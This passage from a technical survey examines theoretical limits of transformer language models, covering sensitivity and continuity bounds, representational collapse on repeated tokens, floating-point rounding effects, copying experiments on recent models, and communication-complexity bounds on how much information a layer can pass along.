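| 32 | $2.9\times10^{13}$ | $2\times10^{29}$ | $10^{68}$ |

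With 32 layers, the bound does not fall below 1 until the prompt has about $10^{68}$ tokens. It increases with length until it peaks at 29 trillion tokens, whatever the value of $C$. The formula therefore can't show that a token's influence declines within any existing context window for a 32-layer model.

This calculation sets $C$ to 1 for convenience rather than estimating it. In the proof, the limit on attention weights contributes a factor of $e^{2S}$ at each layer. If every layer had a spread of 20 and nothing else contributed to $C$, then $C$ would be $e^{640}$, or about $10^{278}$, and the horizon would move to about $10^{369}$ tokens.

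Even for the transformer that proves the bound tight, the formula greatly overestimates the horizon. With 32 layers and the output scaled as before, the bound holds with $C=1$ at every length above two tokens. The formula then guarantees that the first token's effect is below 0.1 only beyond about $10^{69}$ tokens. The effect actually falls that low at about 4 billion tokens, so the formula is wrong by 59 orders of magnitude even though it matches the rate at which sensitivity eventually shrinks.

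### A fixed margin and written reasoning

Qiao and colleagues use the sensitivity bound to prove that no single transformer can solve certain tasks at every length while keeping a fixed margin at every step. These are tasks in which changing relatively few tokens can change the answer, however long the input. Arithmetic is one example, since changing one digit in a long sum changes the result.

The theorem also covers written reasoning of any length. If two long prompts differ in one digit and have different answers, a model that answers both correctly must write texts that diverge at some point. Up to that point, it has appended identical text to both prompts, so the contexts still differ in only one token and have become longer. The bound then makes the next-token scores almost the same for both. But if the model picks different tokens by a fixed margin, the scores must differ by a fixed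 amount, which is impossible once the prompts are long enough.

A year earlier, Pasten and colleagues had noted that their results cover only a constant number of reasoning steps, and suggested that letting the number grow with the input might avoid the limit. The argument from the first point of divergence rules this out as long as the margin is fixed. Qiao and colleagues prove that agents can still avoid the limit by using external memory.

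### Continuity and isolation

Pasten and colleagues prove a less precise result, which they call continuity, for a wider class of models. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, then no next-token probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. The same $\delta$ works at every length. If $\delta$ were 0.1% for some model, changing any 1,000 tokens of a million-token prompt, other than the last token, would move no probability by more than $\varepsilon$.

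A change at an early position can have a large effect. The proof lets the vectors there change freely but shows that these positions make up only a small share of a long prompt, so later positions give them little total weight. The proof requires only that the functions inside each layer be continuous and that the positional encoding stay within a fixed range. Unlike Barbero and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a repeated last token, the continuity theorem covers replacing any sufficiently small share of the tokens. But it gives no value for $\delta$, so calculating a horizon from it requires examining a particular model.

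Continuity implies isolation, meaning that a model that has learned one sequence can't learn any other sequence close enough to it, unless the two differ in only finitely many places. Pasten and colleagues say that a model eventually learns an infinite sequence if, from some length onwards, it gives the correct next token the highest probability by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose that a model has learned one sequence, and consider a neighbouring sequence that differs from it in infinitely many places but only in a small share of all places. By continuity, the model predicts nearly the same probabilities for both. It therefore predicts the learned sequence's next token even where the neighbour has a different one, and so makes infinitely many mistakes on the neighbour.

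A transformer that meets the assumptions can eventually learn at most one of these four sequences: the all-zero sequence and the sequences with 1s only at the powers of 2, at the squares or at the primes. This is because the share of positions where any two of them differ tends to zero. The model can learn any finite set of periodic sequences, but not all periodic sequences at once. If it has learned the all-zero sequence, a pattern with a single 1 in every thousand or every million symbols will be too close to it for the model to learn both. According to Pasten and colleagues, a model either cannot learn some simple patterns or must predict them with a margin that shrinks as the input grows.

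The theorem treats the powers of 2 and the primes in the same way, but the conflict can arise at vastly different lengths. The first million positions include 20 powers of 2, 1,000 squares and 78,498 primes (7.8%). If $\delta$ were 1% for some model and the relevant margin, the powers of 2 would be close enough to the all-zero sequence within about a thousand tokens, while the primes would take more than $10^{43}$ tokens.

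The paper's experiments are meant to show that these limits matter at ordinary lengths. In the test with 190 zeros, flipping one zero never changed a model's next-token prediction, as one would expect from continuity. But the unchanged prediction isn't a failure, because 0 is still a sensible continuation of such a string.

A test on Python code is more informative because the correct answers differ. Pasten and colleagues prepared 100 pairs of functions, one correct and the other with a syntax error, that differed in a single token, and asked models whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 in none. On shorter functions, models trained to follow instructions failed in more than 15% of cases and base models in more than 80%. Instruction training changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so continuity applies to both groups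 and can't by itself explain the difference. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, both from 2025, did much better than the others but still failed in at least 20% of cases. Attributing these errors to continuity would require showing that $\delta$ for these models is larger than one token in a few hundred, but the paper doesn't calculate $\delta$.

In the periodic test, Llama-2-7B had to continue repeating patterns such as 0001, with periods from 2 to 40. It failed beyond a certain period, and that period seemed to increase when the prompt contained 4 or 10 repetitions instead of one. Extra repetitions leave the share of 1s unchanged, so isolation does not explain this improvement. Two small Gemma models showed no such limit in the range tested. A learned ability to continue patterns from examples explains both results more naturally.

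### Ways around dilution

All of these bounds fail if a model breaks one of their assumptions. A direct way to do so is to let the scores grow with the length of the prompt, for instance by multiplying them by $s\ln n$ for some constant $s$. If a token's original score exceeds the others by $g$, its weight becomes

$$\frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg}+n-1}$$

When $sg$ is greater than 1, the token's weight approaches 1 as the prompt grows. When $sg$ is exactly 1, the weight stays near one half, and when $sg$ is smaller, the weight still falls toward 0, but more slowly than $1/n$. Pasten and colleagues, who trace the method to David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022), substituted it for ordinary softmax in existing models and found that small edits changed the next token much more often. The models became more sensitive to edits, but not necessarily more accurate.

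The models in that comparison use ordinary softmax as released. Developers of commercial models rarely publish whether they use logarithmic scaling, so it is hard to establish how common it is. A model with ordinary softmax can get the same benefit up to a finite length by learning a large enough spread. For example, an advantage of 13.8 gives a single token half the attention weight at a million tokens without any scaling.

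Hahn also studied hard attention, in which a head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring token, so nothing is diluted. Such a head can detect a single 0 in a string of 1s of any length, the task the toy model failed at 2,000 tokens. But Hahn proved that hard attention still fails on PARITY. A small share of the input symbols can be fixed so that every head attends to only a few positions, and almost all the remaining symbols then have no effect.

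Positional encodings without a fixed range can also avoid this dilution. If the model subtracts the distance to each token from its score, and the scores are otherwise equal, each step back reduces the weight by a factor of $e$. The most recent token then keeps 63% of the weight however long the prompt is, but a token 100 places back has a weight of about $10^{-44}$. Other constructions are less skewed toward recent tokens. Pasten and colleagues cite a transformer by Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer that computes PARITY using an unbounded encoding. Rotary and sinusoidal encodings stay within a fixed range, and Pasten and colleagues think their assumptions cover most modern language models.

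Layer normalisation can undo dilution. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the vector contains only the diluted signal, this division restores the signal to full strength, whether its size was 0.1 or one billionth. According to Pasten and colleagues, Chiang and Cholak used this to compute PARITY with arbitrarily high certainty. In practice, implementations add a small positive constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the operation continuous, so the theorems apply again.

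Because of the constant added to the variance, normalisation cannot restore a diluted signal as the input length goes to infinity, but it can at the lengths people use. If the constant is $10^{-5}$, one normalisation can enlarge a very small signal by a factor of up to about 316. A signal of one millionth becomes 0.0003, and a second normalisation raises it to about 0.1. This requires the rest of the vector to cancel out, which a designer can arrange but which may not happen in a trained model. This possible amplification is another reason why $C$ can be enormous, and why a bound that holds for every transformer has to be loose.

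Finally, a model can work without a fixed margin. With exact arithmetic, the toy model's average for a string with one 0 is $1-1/n$, which is below 1 at every length. A rule that reports a 0 whenever the average is below 1 therefore never fails, even though the margin shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Such a rule works with greedy decoding but not with sampling, because two tokens with nearly equal scores have nearly equal probabilities of being sampled. Qiao and colleagues note that deployed models typically sample.

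Qiao and colleagues also prove a theorem about greedy decoding. It concerns two long prompts that require different next tokens, a and b, but produce almost the same scores. For the model to get both right, its built-in bias toward a over b must lie in a very narrow range. This range shrinks as the prompts get longer, and in the limit only one value may remain. If training produces weights from a continuous probability distribution, the chance of hitting that value is zero. The theorem assumes that the model has only a limited number of ways to write out its reasoning for each input. Its conclusion concerns success at all lengths, so a trained model could still succeed up to any given length.

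The argument also depends on exact numbers. If numbers are stored at fixed precision, there are finitely many possible sets of weights, and a particular set can have a probability above zero. Qiao and colleagues state that the sensitivity bound no longer holds with rounding. Two values that differ by a billionth can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and rounding then pushes them further apart. More often they round to the same number, and the difference disappears long before the bound would require it to.

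## How the input changes a model's numerical resolution

The counting bounds assume that a model rounds every internal value to the same grid of spacing $\varepsilon$, and the sensitivity theorem assumes no rounding. On actual hardware, the size of the rounding step depends on the number being rounded, which depends on the prompt. A model can therefore preserve a small difference between two prompts but round two other, equally similar prompts to the same internal state. This dependence of rounding on the prompt is called input-dependent discretisation. In work on state-space models, an alternative to transformers, the same phrase refers to a learned step size that the model computes from the input and uses to update its memory.

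### Spacing grows with magnitude

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. The exponent selects a range between consecutive powers of 2, and the fraction divides that range into 128 equal steps. Numbers between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ are therefore $2^{k-7}$ apart. Just above 1, the step is 1/128. The number 100 lies between 64 and 128, where the step is 0.5, which is 64 times larger.

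Each layer adds its result to the current vector, so the step size determines which results are lost to rounding. If a layer adds 0.2 to a coordinate of 1, the sum rounds to 1.203. If the coordinate is 100, the sum rounds back to 100 and the layer's contribution is lost. Ten layers that each add 0.2 would also leave the coordinate at 100, although a single layer that adds 2 would raise it to 102.

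Meyer and colleagues put the largest coordinate at about 309 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 10.7 for Gemma-3 270M. Their assumed spacing, $\varepsilon$, is the gap between numbers just above 1 in fp16, a 16-bit format with a longer fraction than bf16. At 309, fp16 numbers are 0.25 apart, or 256 times $\varepsilon$, and bf16 numbers are 2 apart.

Representable numbers are also closer together near zero, so the way a model encodes a fact can matter more than the number format. The toy model from the first section averages a string of 1s with a single 0 in it and gets $1-1/n$, which bf16 rounds to 1 from 512 tokens on. If the same head, with the same weights and number format, instead represented each 0 by the value 1 and each 1 by the value 0, the average would be $1/n$, which bf16 can store to within 0.4% for any $n$ up to about $10^{38}$. If representable numbers were evenly spaced, both encodings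 would fail at the same input length.

### Refining the counting bound with measured geometry

The basic counting bound on the slope, the number of output tokens per prompt vector, assumes that every coordinate uses the full range from $-r$ to $r$, and that every token is the model's top choice in an equally large region of the space. To replace the assumption about range, Meyer and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts of random tokens through each model and recorded the range $w_i$ of each coordinate. The bound then becomes

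$$\text{slope} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln(1+w_i/\varepsilon)}{\ln|V|}$$

They call this shape an ellipsoid, but under the distance they use, it is a box with unequal sides. For Pythia-160M it lowers the bound by 14%, which means a typical coordinate uses about a fifth of the full range. Shrinking the range has so little effect because the range appears inside a logarithm in the bound. They also tried enclosing the vectors in a cone. Their measured angle implies that the cone for Pythia-160M fills less than $10^{-60}$ of the ball around it, but it lowers the bound by only about 1.5%.

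Unequal regions tighten the bound further. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and one is the top choice in 90% of the space and the other in 10%. A ten-token sequence containing five of each then occupies about 1/169,000 of the space, compared with 1/1,024 if the regions were equal. Rounding therefore makes typical sequences inaccessible at a shorter length, although sequences made mostly of the common token get more space than they would with equal regions.

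The table gives each version of the bound divided by the slope from the cramming tests on book text.

| Model | Basic | Cone | Ellipsoid | Ellipsoid, unequal regions | Ellipsoid, variable spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.2 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
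| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 14.3 | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 13.4 |

The lowest ratios, from 4.6 to 10.8, are less well supported than the basic bound. Meyer and colleagues estimate a long sequence's region by multiplying its tokens' shares as if they were independent, and offer only a hypothesis for why this is conservative. The ranges come from ordinary tokens, but the optimiser can place a soft prompt's vectors outside those ranges. The refined threshold is the length at which at least half of all sequences are inaccessible. Book passages could remain accessible beyond that length because they consist largely of common tokens, which have large regions.

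Replacing the uniform grid with realistic spacing makes the result worse. The ratios in the last column, which combines variable spacing with the ellipsoid, are 9% to 26% higher than those for the ellipsoid alone. Floating-point numbers are densest near zero, and about 71% of the positive fp16 numbers below 64 are smaller than 1. A bound that counts every representable number includes all of these, but Meyer and colleagues note that most internal values lie far from zero. The bound remains valid, but it counts many values that rarely occur in the model.

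Part of the increase seems to come from a constant in the appendix's formula, which allows 4,096 values between neighbouring powers of 2, while fp16 has 1,024. If the published column uses that formula, correcting it would lower the ratios by about 1 to 2.2. Two models would then fall slightly below the ellipsoid column, and the other five would stay above it. Either way, variable spacing barely affects this kind of bound, because a count of distinguishable prompts depends only on the logarithm of the resolution. The spacing matters much more when the correct answer depends on one small difference.

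### Why repetition produces nearly equal averages

Suppose that a head gives every token equal weight, and that a prompt consists of an opening marker with the value 0 followed by $n$ ones. The average is $n/(n+1)$. Adding another 1 raises it by

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

The difference between the averages for n and n + 1 ones shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the input length. At n = 50 it is about 0.0004, and both averages round to 251/256 in bf16. From n = 511 on, every average rounds to 1.

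Adding a token can change the average more when the input is varied. If 50 tokens are half ones and half zeros, their average is 0.5, and adding a 1 raises it to 0.510. That change is 26 times as large as the one in the run of ones, and it is not lost to rounding. In general, adding a token with value $v$ to $n$ tokens with average $A$ changes the average by $(v-A)/(n+1)$. In a long run of identical tokens, $A$ is already close to $v$, so the change is tiny.

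### The collapse theorem

Barbero and colleagues call the convergence in their theorem representational collapse. It concerns two long prompts that are identical except that one repeats the last token. The proof compares their last positions layer by layer. Both hold the same token, so they start with the same vector. In the longer prompt, every earlier token is one step further from the last position. If the influence of position fades with distance, this shift hardly changes the scores of most tokens. Because the scores are bounded, the extra token's share of the attention vanishes as the prompts grow. The two attention-weighted averages therefore converge, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The last token has to be a repeat because each layer adds its result to the current vector, so a difference between the last tokens would carry forward undiluted.

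The assumption about position is a serious restriction. Rotary encoding turns pairs of coordinates by an angle proportional to the distance between two tokens, and the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. Moving one token further away changes that angle by the same amount whether the token is 10 or 10,000 places back. Barbero and colleagues took from the original paper on rotary encodings the claim that they fade with distance. They acknowledge that later work found this doesn't always hold, and they leave a precise treatment to future work.

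They also show that the conclusion can fail without the assumption. If one set of scores alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the total difference between the two sets of attention weights is 0.92 out of a maximum of 2 at every length.

To support the claim for other encodings, they simulated one untrained attention layer with 64 coordinates and random vectors. The collapse occurred at similar lengths with rotary encodings, two other encodings, and no encoding. But random vectors give no token a consistently high score, so the result is weak evidence about a trained head that has learned to pick out one token.

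*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better argument for runs of identical tokens. Rotary encoding acts on the attention scores. In the first layer, identical tokens all contribute the same vector to the average, so moving weight from one copy to another does not change that average. Position can affect the result only through the weight on other tokens, such as the marker at the start of the prompt.

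### Measurements on Gemma and Gemini in 2024

Barbero and colleagues looked for the collapse inside Gemma 7B, an open Google model. They asked it to count the ones in a sequence, and compared its last-layer vectors before and after adding one more 1 to the sequence. When the sequence contained only ones, the difference was close to machine precision at around 50 digits. With random digits, the difference also shrank with length, but more slowly. In a copying prompt, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

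If the vectors for $n$ and $n+1$ ones round to the same numbers, a model that answers in one pass must get at least one of the two counts wrong. This doesn't depend on how the vectors became equal, so it holds for Gemma wherever the measured difference reaches zero. Barbero and colleagues expect models that run in shorter number formats to reach that point sooner, but they didn't test accuracy in different formats.

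The better-known failures they report come from Gemini 1.5, whose internal vectors they didn't measure. In the last-element test, errors began at about 300 elements. They also asked for the first element of a sequence made up of a zero followed by ones, which was considerably easier. Moving the question from before the formatting instruction to after it changed the accuracy but didn't prevent the eventual failure.

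The collapse theorem is about distinguishing a single last token from a repeated one, so it doesn't directly cover the last-element test, which requires the model to distinguish a final 0 from a final 1. In the main prompt, the question also comes after the sequence, so the 0 isn't the last token of the input. With 300 other tokens that all have the same score, an attention head can still put half of its weight on the 0 if the 0's score is 5.7 higher than theirs.

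Barbero and colleagues use a separate bound for the effects of position and wording. It limits a token's influence on the final vector by a sum over all the paths between them. In a three-layer model, the last token of a 100-token prompt has one path to the final vector, while the first token has 5,050. Each path counts in proportion to the attention weights along it, so a hint that changes the weights can change the bound, although the derivation treats the weights as independent of the input for simplicity. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a higher limit for the first token doesn't establish that its influence is larger. The bound is compatible with the observed pattern but doesn't predict the length at which errors begin.

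In the counting tests, Gemini's errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer was 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that it was estimating rather than counting. Rounding can explain why a model confuses 150 ones with 151, but not why 100 was more common than other wrong answers. A preference for round numbers that are common in text seems more likely to come from training.

### Copying tests on 2026 models

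Guo and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models had to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters and stop at the right point. Some strings were random, some were made of blocks of a repeated letter, with blocks averaging about 100 letters, and some repeated a single letter. The researchers ran 50 trials for each length and type of string. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off, Gemini at low and medium reasoning, and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning.

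The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repetitive ones, either stopping early or continuing far too long. These newer models therefore still had some form of the weakness that Barbero and colleagues reported in 2024. The tasks differ, however, because copying a string requires the model to keep track of its progress, while the older test required a single element.

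Random strings are easier to copy because the last few letters copied usually occur only once in the source, so the model can find them there and output the letter that follows. In a run of identical letters, every place looks the same. This is a problem even with exact arithmetic, so the contrast between random and repetitive strings isn't by itself evidence of rounding. Some failures have no obvious connection to either rounding or finding the right place in the source. Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated letter and in 43 of 250 with blocks, but never with random strings.

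Tokenisation also changes how many items a model has to count. One OpenAI tokeniser turns 300 copies of the letter b into 75 tokens of four letters each, so a model that uses it has to count 75 items rather than 300. But a run whose length isn't a multiple of four ends in a different token.

### When a running total stops growing

Guo and colleagues also prove that rounding can stop a model's count from increasing as more tokens are added. Computing attention requires adding up one term for each token. Suppose a computer adds ones from left to right and rounds the total to bf16 after each step. The total grows normally to 256, where the gap to the next bf16 number is 2. Adding another one gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds it to 256, so the total stays there however many ones follow.

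In a multi-layer model, this happens in each layer in turn. Once the vectors in one layer stop changing along a run, the next layer adds up identical terms and eventually reaches a fixed total too. Beyond some length, another repeated token does not change the next-token scores at all. A model that has copied every letter correctly up to that point then can't stop before the context window is full, because the scores that produced the last letter produce another one at every step.

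For a model with $p$-bit numbers, $D$ layers and no positional encodings, this point provably comes after at most $D \cdot 2^p$ repeated tokens, or about 2.1 million for 32 layers and 16-bit numbers. This limit is very loose because it leaves room for the total to pass through every possible 16-bit value before it stops. In the example above, the total stopped after 256 terms.

The theorem applies to models without positional encodings and to some in which position affects the score only through a penalty that eventually becomes constant. It doesn't cover rotary encodings. It also requires addition from left to right with rounding at every step, and Guo and colleagues say they don't know whether the argument extends to other ways of adding. Attention software commonly adds in blocks and keeps its totals in 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit running total of ones would keep growing until about 16.8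 million. The overruns in the 2026 models resemble the predicted loop, but the theorem doesn't show that they have the same cause.

### Copying repetitive text at low precision

Guo and colleagues trained small transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters, then tested them near that length. They trained each type of transformer three times from different random starting points. The table shows the mean percentage of strings copied perfectly, including the end marker. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token.

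| Positional method | Random letters | Repeated blocks | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| ALiBi variant with short windows | 100 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Rotary | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| Value rotation | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Value rotation rotates the vectors that a head averages, whereas ordinary rotary encoding only changes the attention scores. The head's output therefore encodes the distance to the token it attends to, even if all its attention weight is on one marker. In this experiment, four heads encoded distance in cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens. A distance of 1,000 leaves remainders of 0, 6, 10 and 12 when divided by these numbers, and no other distance below 5,005, their product, leaves the same four.

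This code needs very little precision because no head has to distinguish more than 13 angles. The successful models had two layers, while the others had six. Guo and colleagues also simulated coarser, 8-bit rounding of the inputs and weights in the successful models' linear layers, whereas the six-layer models used bf16. Some other operations, including calculating the angles, used longer formats. The successful models copied almost perfectly up to 5,000 letters, two and a half times the longest training length. At 5,008, where distances begin to share remainders, their accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%.

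Coarse rounding therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from copying thousands of repeated letters. It limits models that represent length as a small change in an average, but a model can represent length in other ways. The design was tailored to this task, and Guo and colleagues haven't tested how combining value rotation with rotary encoding affects general language ability.

### Rotary encodings at limited precision

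Even rotary encodings, which the collapse and running-total theorems don't cover, have to store angles in a finite number of bits. Liu (2026) argues in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* that this limits the context length. The limit depends on the base, a number that determines how slowly the slowest pair of coordinates turns. That pair completes a full turn after about $2\pi$ times the base. Liu requires the context to be shorter than one full turn, which allows about 62,832 tokens for a base of 10,000. A million-token context would need a base above about 159,000.

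This condition isn't necessary for telling positions apart, because several cycles can together identify a position long after each has repeated. In the value-rotation models, for example, the slowest component repeats every 13 tokens, but the models copied strings of 5,000. These models apply the rotation differently from ordinary rotary models, so their result doesn't show that ordinary ones can do the same.

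Liu also claims that the base has an upper limit. With a large base, the slowest angles change so little from one token to the next that rounding can erase the change. According to Liu, this creates a hard barrier to going beyond a million tokens, whatever the architecture or training.

The position of such a barrier must depend on how the software computes the angles. Around position 100,000, bf16 numbers are 512 apart, so a program that stored positions in this format would give hundreds of neighbouring tokens the same angle. In 32-bit format, angles just below one million radians are 1/16 of a radian apart, which is fine enough for the fastest pair to distinguish neighbouring tokens. Guo and colleagues note that a widely used implementation of Llama computes the angles and their sines and cosines in 32 bits and only then converts them to the model's working format. This conversion still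 loses detail in the slowest pairs, but the faster ones can separate nearby tokens. A barrier at one million tokens would therefore have to be shown for a particular implementation, and a larger number format could move it.

### Separating rounding from training

Guo and colleagues trained three rotary models whose mean accuracy on strings of a single repeated letter was 25.7%, with a standard deviation of 36.7 points. One model must therefore have reached about 68% while the other two stayed below 10%. All three had the same architecture, number format and distribution of training strings, so their accuracy differed because of the random starting point and the course of training. The precision of the format can't have forced the two weaker models to fail as often as they did.

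Rounding best explains errors on highly repetitive input, where a model has to detect a change in an average of nearly identical vectors. It explains less well why a model misses a sentence in an ordinary report, because the surrounding words vary and a head that gives the sentence a large weight can keep its contribution well above the rounding step. The 2024 and 2026 experiments don't establish how often rounding matters in such cases.

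Running the same trained model on the same prompts in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic would directly test whether rounding causes the errors. If it does, the errors should begin at a greater length in 32-bit arithmetic. Recording the final vectors in the same runs would show whether the difference between two prompts had vanished when the model gave the wrong answer. Barbero and colleagues measured vectors in Gemma and errors at greater lengths in Gemini, so their results do not test the link between the two.

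## How much information the task requires

A model's accuracy can differ greatly between two questions about the same document, even with the same number format. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) tested language models on collections of hotel reviews. The models were far better at finding the one negative review in a positive collection than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive. The researchers made sure that a baseline model could judge each review separately, so the difficulty lay in combining the judgements.

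Task capacity compares how much information about the input must reach the position where the model answers and how much the model can carry there. The amount required varies greatly between tasks, even for inputs of the same length.

### What has to reach the answer

A decoder-only model can't look ahead, so what it computes from the first part of a prompt has to serve every possible continuation. To find out how much information a task requires, one can cut the input at some point and ask how much information about the first part must reach the positions after the cut.

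Suppose the first part of the input marks each of 1,000 people yes or no, and the question at the end names one of them. A summary written before the question is known would need 1,000 bits to record all the marks. With attention, the question can determine which earlier token gets the weight, so only that token's information has to pass from the first part to the question. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits.

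No single token shows whether most of the marks in the input are yes. Finding out requires combining a count of the yes marks in the first part of the input with the marks in the rest. That count takes about 10 bits for 1,000 marks and 20 bits for a million.

Suppose two lists, one after the other, each record a yes or no for the same 1,000 people, and the task is to determine whether anyone has a yes on both. Without attention, this again takes 1,000 bits. With attention, the model can check the first list wherever the second has a yes, and one match is enough to answer yes. If the cut falls partway through the second list, the model needs one extra bit to record whether a match has already occurred.

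Finding a name that is on one list but missing from another requires much more information. If the cut falls inside the second list, a name that seems to be missing may have appeared just before the cut, and an attention head that scores earlier tokens one at a time can't detect this. The part before the cut has to record which names are still unmatched, which takes one bit for every possible name.

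The amount of information needed to track a changing state depends on the number of possible states, not on how many times the state changes. Tracking a light switch takes one bit, whether it has been flipped ten times or a million. Tracking the order of 16 objects takes 44.3 bits, because there are about 21 trillion possible orders.

Following links requires the most information of these tasks. If a prompt lists one-way links in arbitrary order and asks whether a route leads from A to B, any link before the cut may matter. Passing on the whole list always works. Schnabel and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of information is enough, and they suspect the true requirement is higher than their lower bound.

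The table gives an amount that is sufficient for each task.

| Task | What crosses the cut | 1,000 items | 1 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve one item | The item | 1 token | 1 token |
| Test whether two yes/no lists overlap | A match, and whether one has occurred | 1 token and 1 bit | 1 token and 1 bit |
| Track the order of 16 objects | The current order | 44.3 bits | 44.3 bits |
| Find a majority | A count | 10 bits | 20 bits |
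| Find a name missing from the second list | All unmatched names | 1,000 bits | 1 million bits |
| Follow links | All links | 10,000 bits | 20 million bits |

How much information sorting requires depends on how the model answers. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 distinct items, so the complete answer contains about 8,530 bits. But a model that writes the sorted list one item at a time only has to identify the next item at each step, which takes 10 bits.

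### A minimum size for one layer

The same reasoning can give a minimum size for a model. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies it to questions that combine two facts. A prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people, then the professions of $n$ women, and the model must give the profession of John's mother.

In this argument, three people share the work of finding the profession of John's mother. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows each woman's profession, and Xavier has to answer. Grace may send Xavier as much as she likes, so he can learn who John's mother is. Faye can't hear Grace, so she doesn't know whose profession Xavier needs. With $n$ women and $n$ possible professions, Faye could have any of $n^n$ lists, so her message needs at least $n\log_2 n$ bits. If it is shorter, two different lists lead to the same message.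 These lists differ for at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.

One attention layer amounts to such a conversation. A head's output at John's position is a weighted average, which splits into sums over the three parts of the prompt:

$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'}$$

Here $F$, $G$ and $X$ are the weighted sums of the vectors from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens, and $F'$, $G'$ and $X'$ are the sums of the weights before normalisation. Faye's part consists of the $d$ numbers in $F$ and the single number $F'$. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, she sends $H(d+1)p$ bits. A single layer can therefore answer every question of this kind only if

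$$H(d+1)p \ge n\log_2 n$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of 128 coordinates in each layer. At 16 bits per number, each layer passes on at most 66,048 bits, enough for lists of about 5,300 people. Lists of a million people would require about 9,700 such heads. Above its limit, a layer must get some questions wrong, but not necessarily all. For lists of 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17% across all possible lists and questions. The guaranteed rate never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

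The proof depends on the layer having to gather professions before it has identified the relevant mother. Peng and colleagues point out that even a plain lookup can fail for this reason. If "where was Einstein born?" follows a long list of birthplaces, a single layer has to collect birthplaces at the last position before Einstein's name has reached it. With more layers, one can copy the name to the last position and the next can use it to find the entry. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails for multiple layers.

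*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the argument to $L$ layers by also lengthening the chain of facts. Each layer counts as one round of messages of $Hdp$ bits. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a trade-off between depth and width. With a fixed number of layers, the width must grow as a power of the input length for the model to follow a chain of a given number of steps exactly.

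Two of the survey's examples overstate the obstacle, because attention links distant positions directly. Yuan and colleagues say that a transformer with $M$ layers can reliably pass information along only $M$ positions, so a carry in a long addition can't travel further than that. In a binary sum, however, the final carry depends only on the highest place where the two digits are equal. Two 1s there produce a carry and two 0s prevent one, while unequal digits pass on the carry from the place below. Once the model has paired up the digits, an attention head that finds this place can determine the final carry, however far away the place is.

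The second example is checking whether two distant strings are identical. Yuan and colleagues note that two people who each hold one string must exchange a number of bits proportional to its length, and they expect transformers to have the same bottleneck. Schnabel and colleagues show that one token and one bit are enough with attention, because the model can search for a mismatch.

This solution requires exact knowledge of positions. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues study idealised transformers that use the same method at every input length. They prove that, under two conditions on these transformers, $C\log N$ bits about the first half of a $2N$-token input are enough to compute everything in the second half. That would be enough for a majority count but not for comparing the two halves. In the limited-bandwidth theory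 of Schnabel and colleagues, comparing the halves is the easier task, because a model can address any position perfectly.

### Easy and hard tasks under limited bandwidth

Schnabel and colleagues call their theoretical model a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It splits the input at an arbitrary point and computes the answer with three functions. The first reduces everything before the split to $a$ bits. The second is applied to each earlier token separately, given the token's position and everything after the split, and determines whether to select it. At most $b$ of the selected tokens get through. The third computes the answer from the $a$ bits, those tokens and everything after the split. The answer has to be correct wherever the split falls. A task is BAPO-easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if they have to grow with the length.

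To prove that a task is hard, one constructs many different first parts of the input that all lead to the same selected tokens. If there are more first parts than possible $a$-bit messages, two first parts must share a message. The proof then supplies a second part that makes the correct answers for these two inputs opposite, although the BAPO can't tell the inputs apart.

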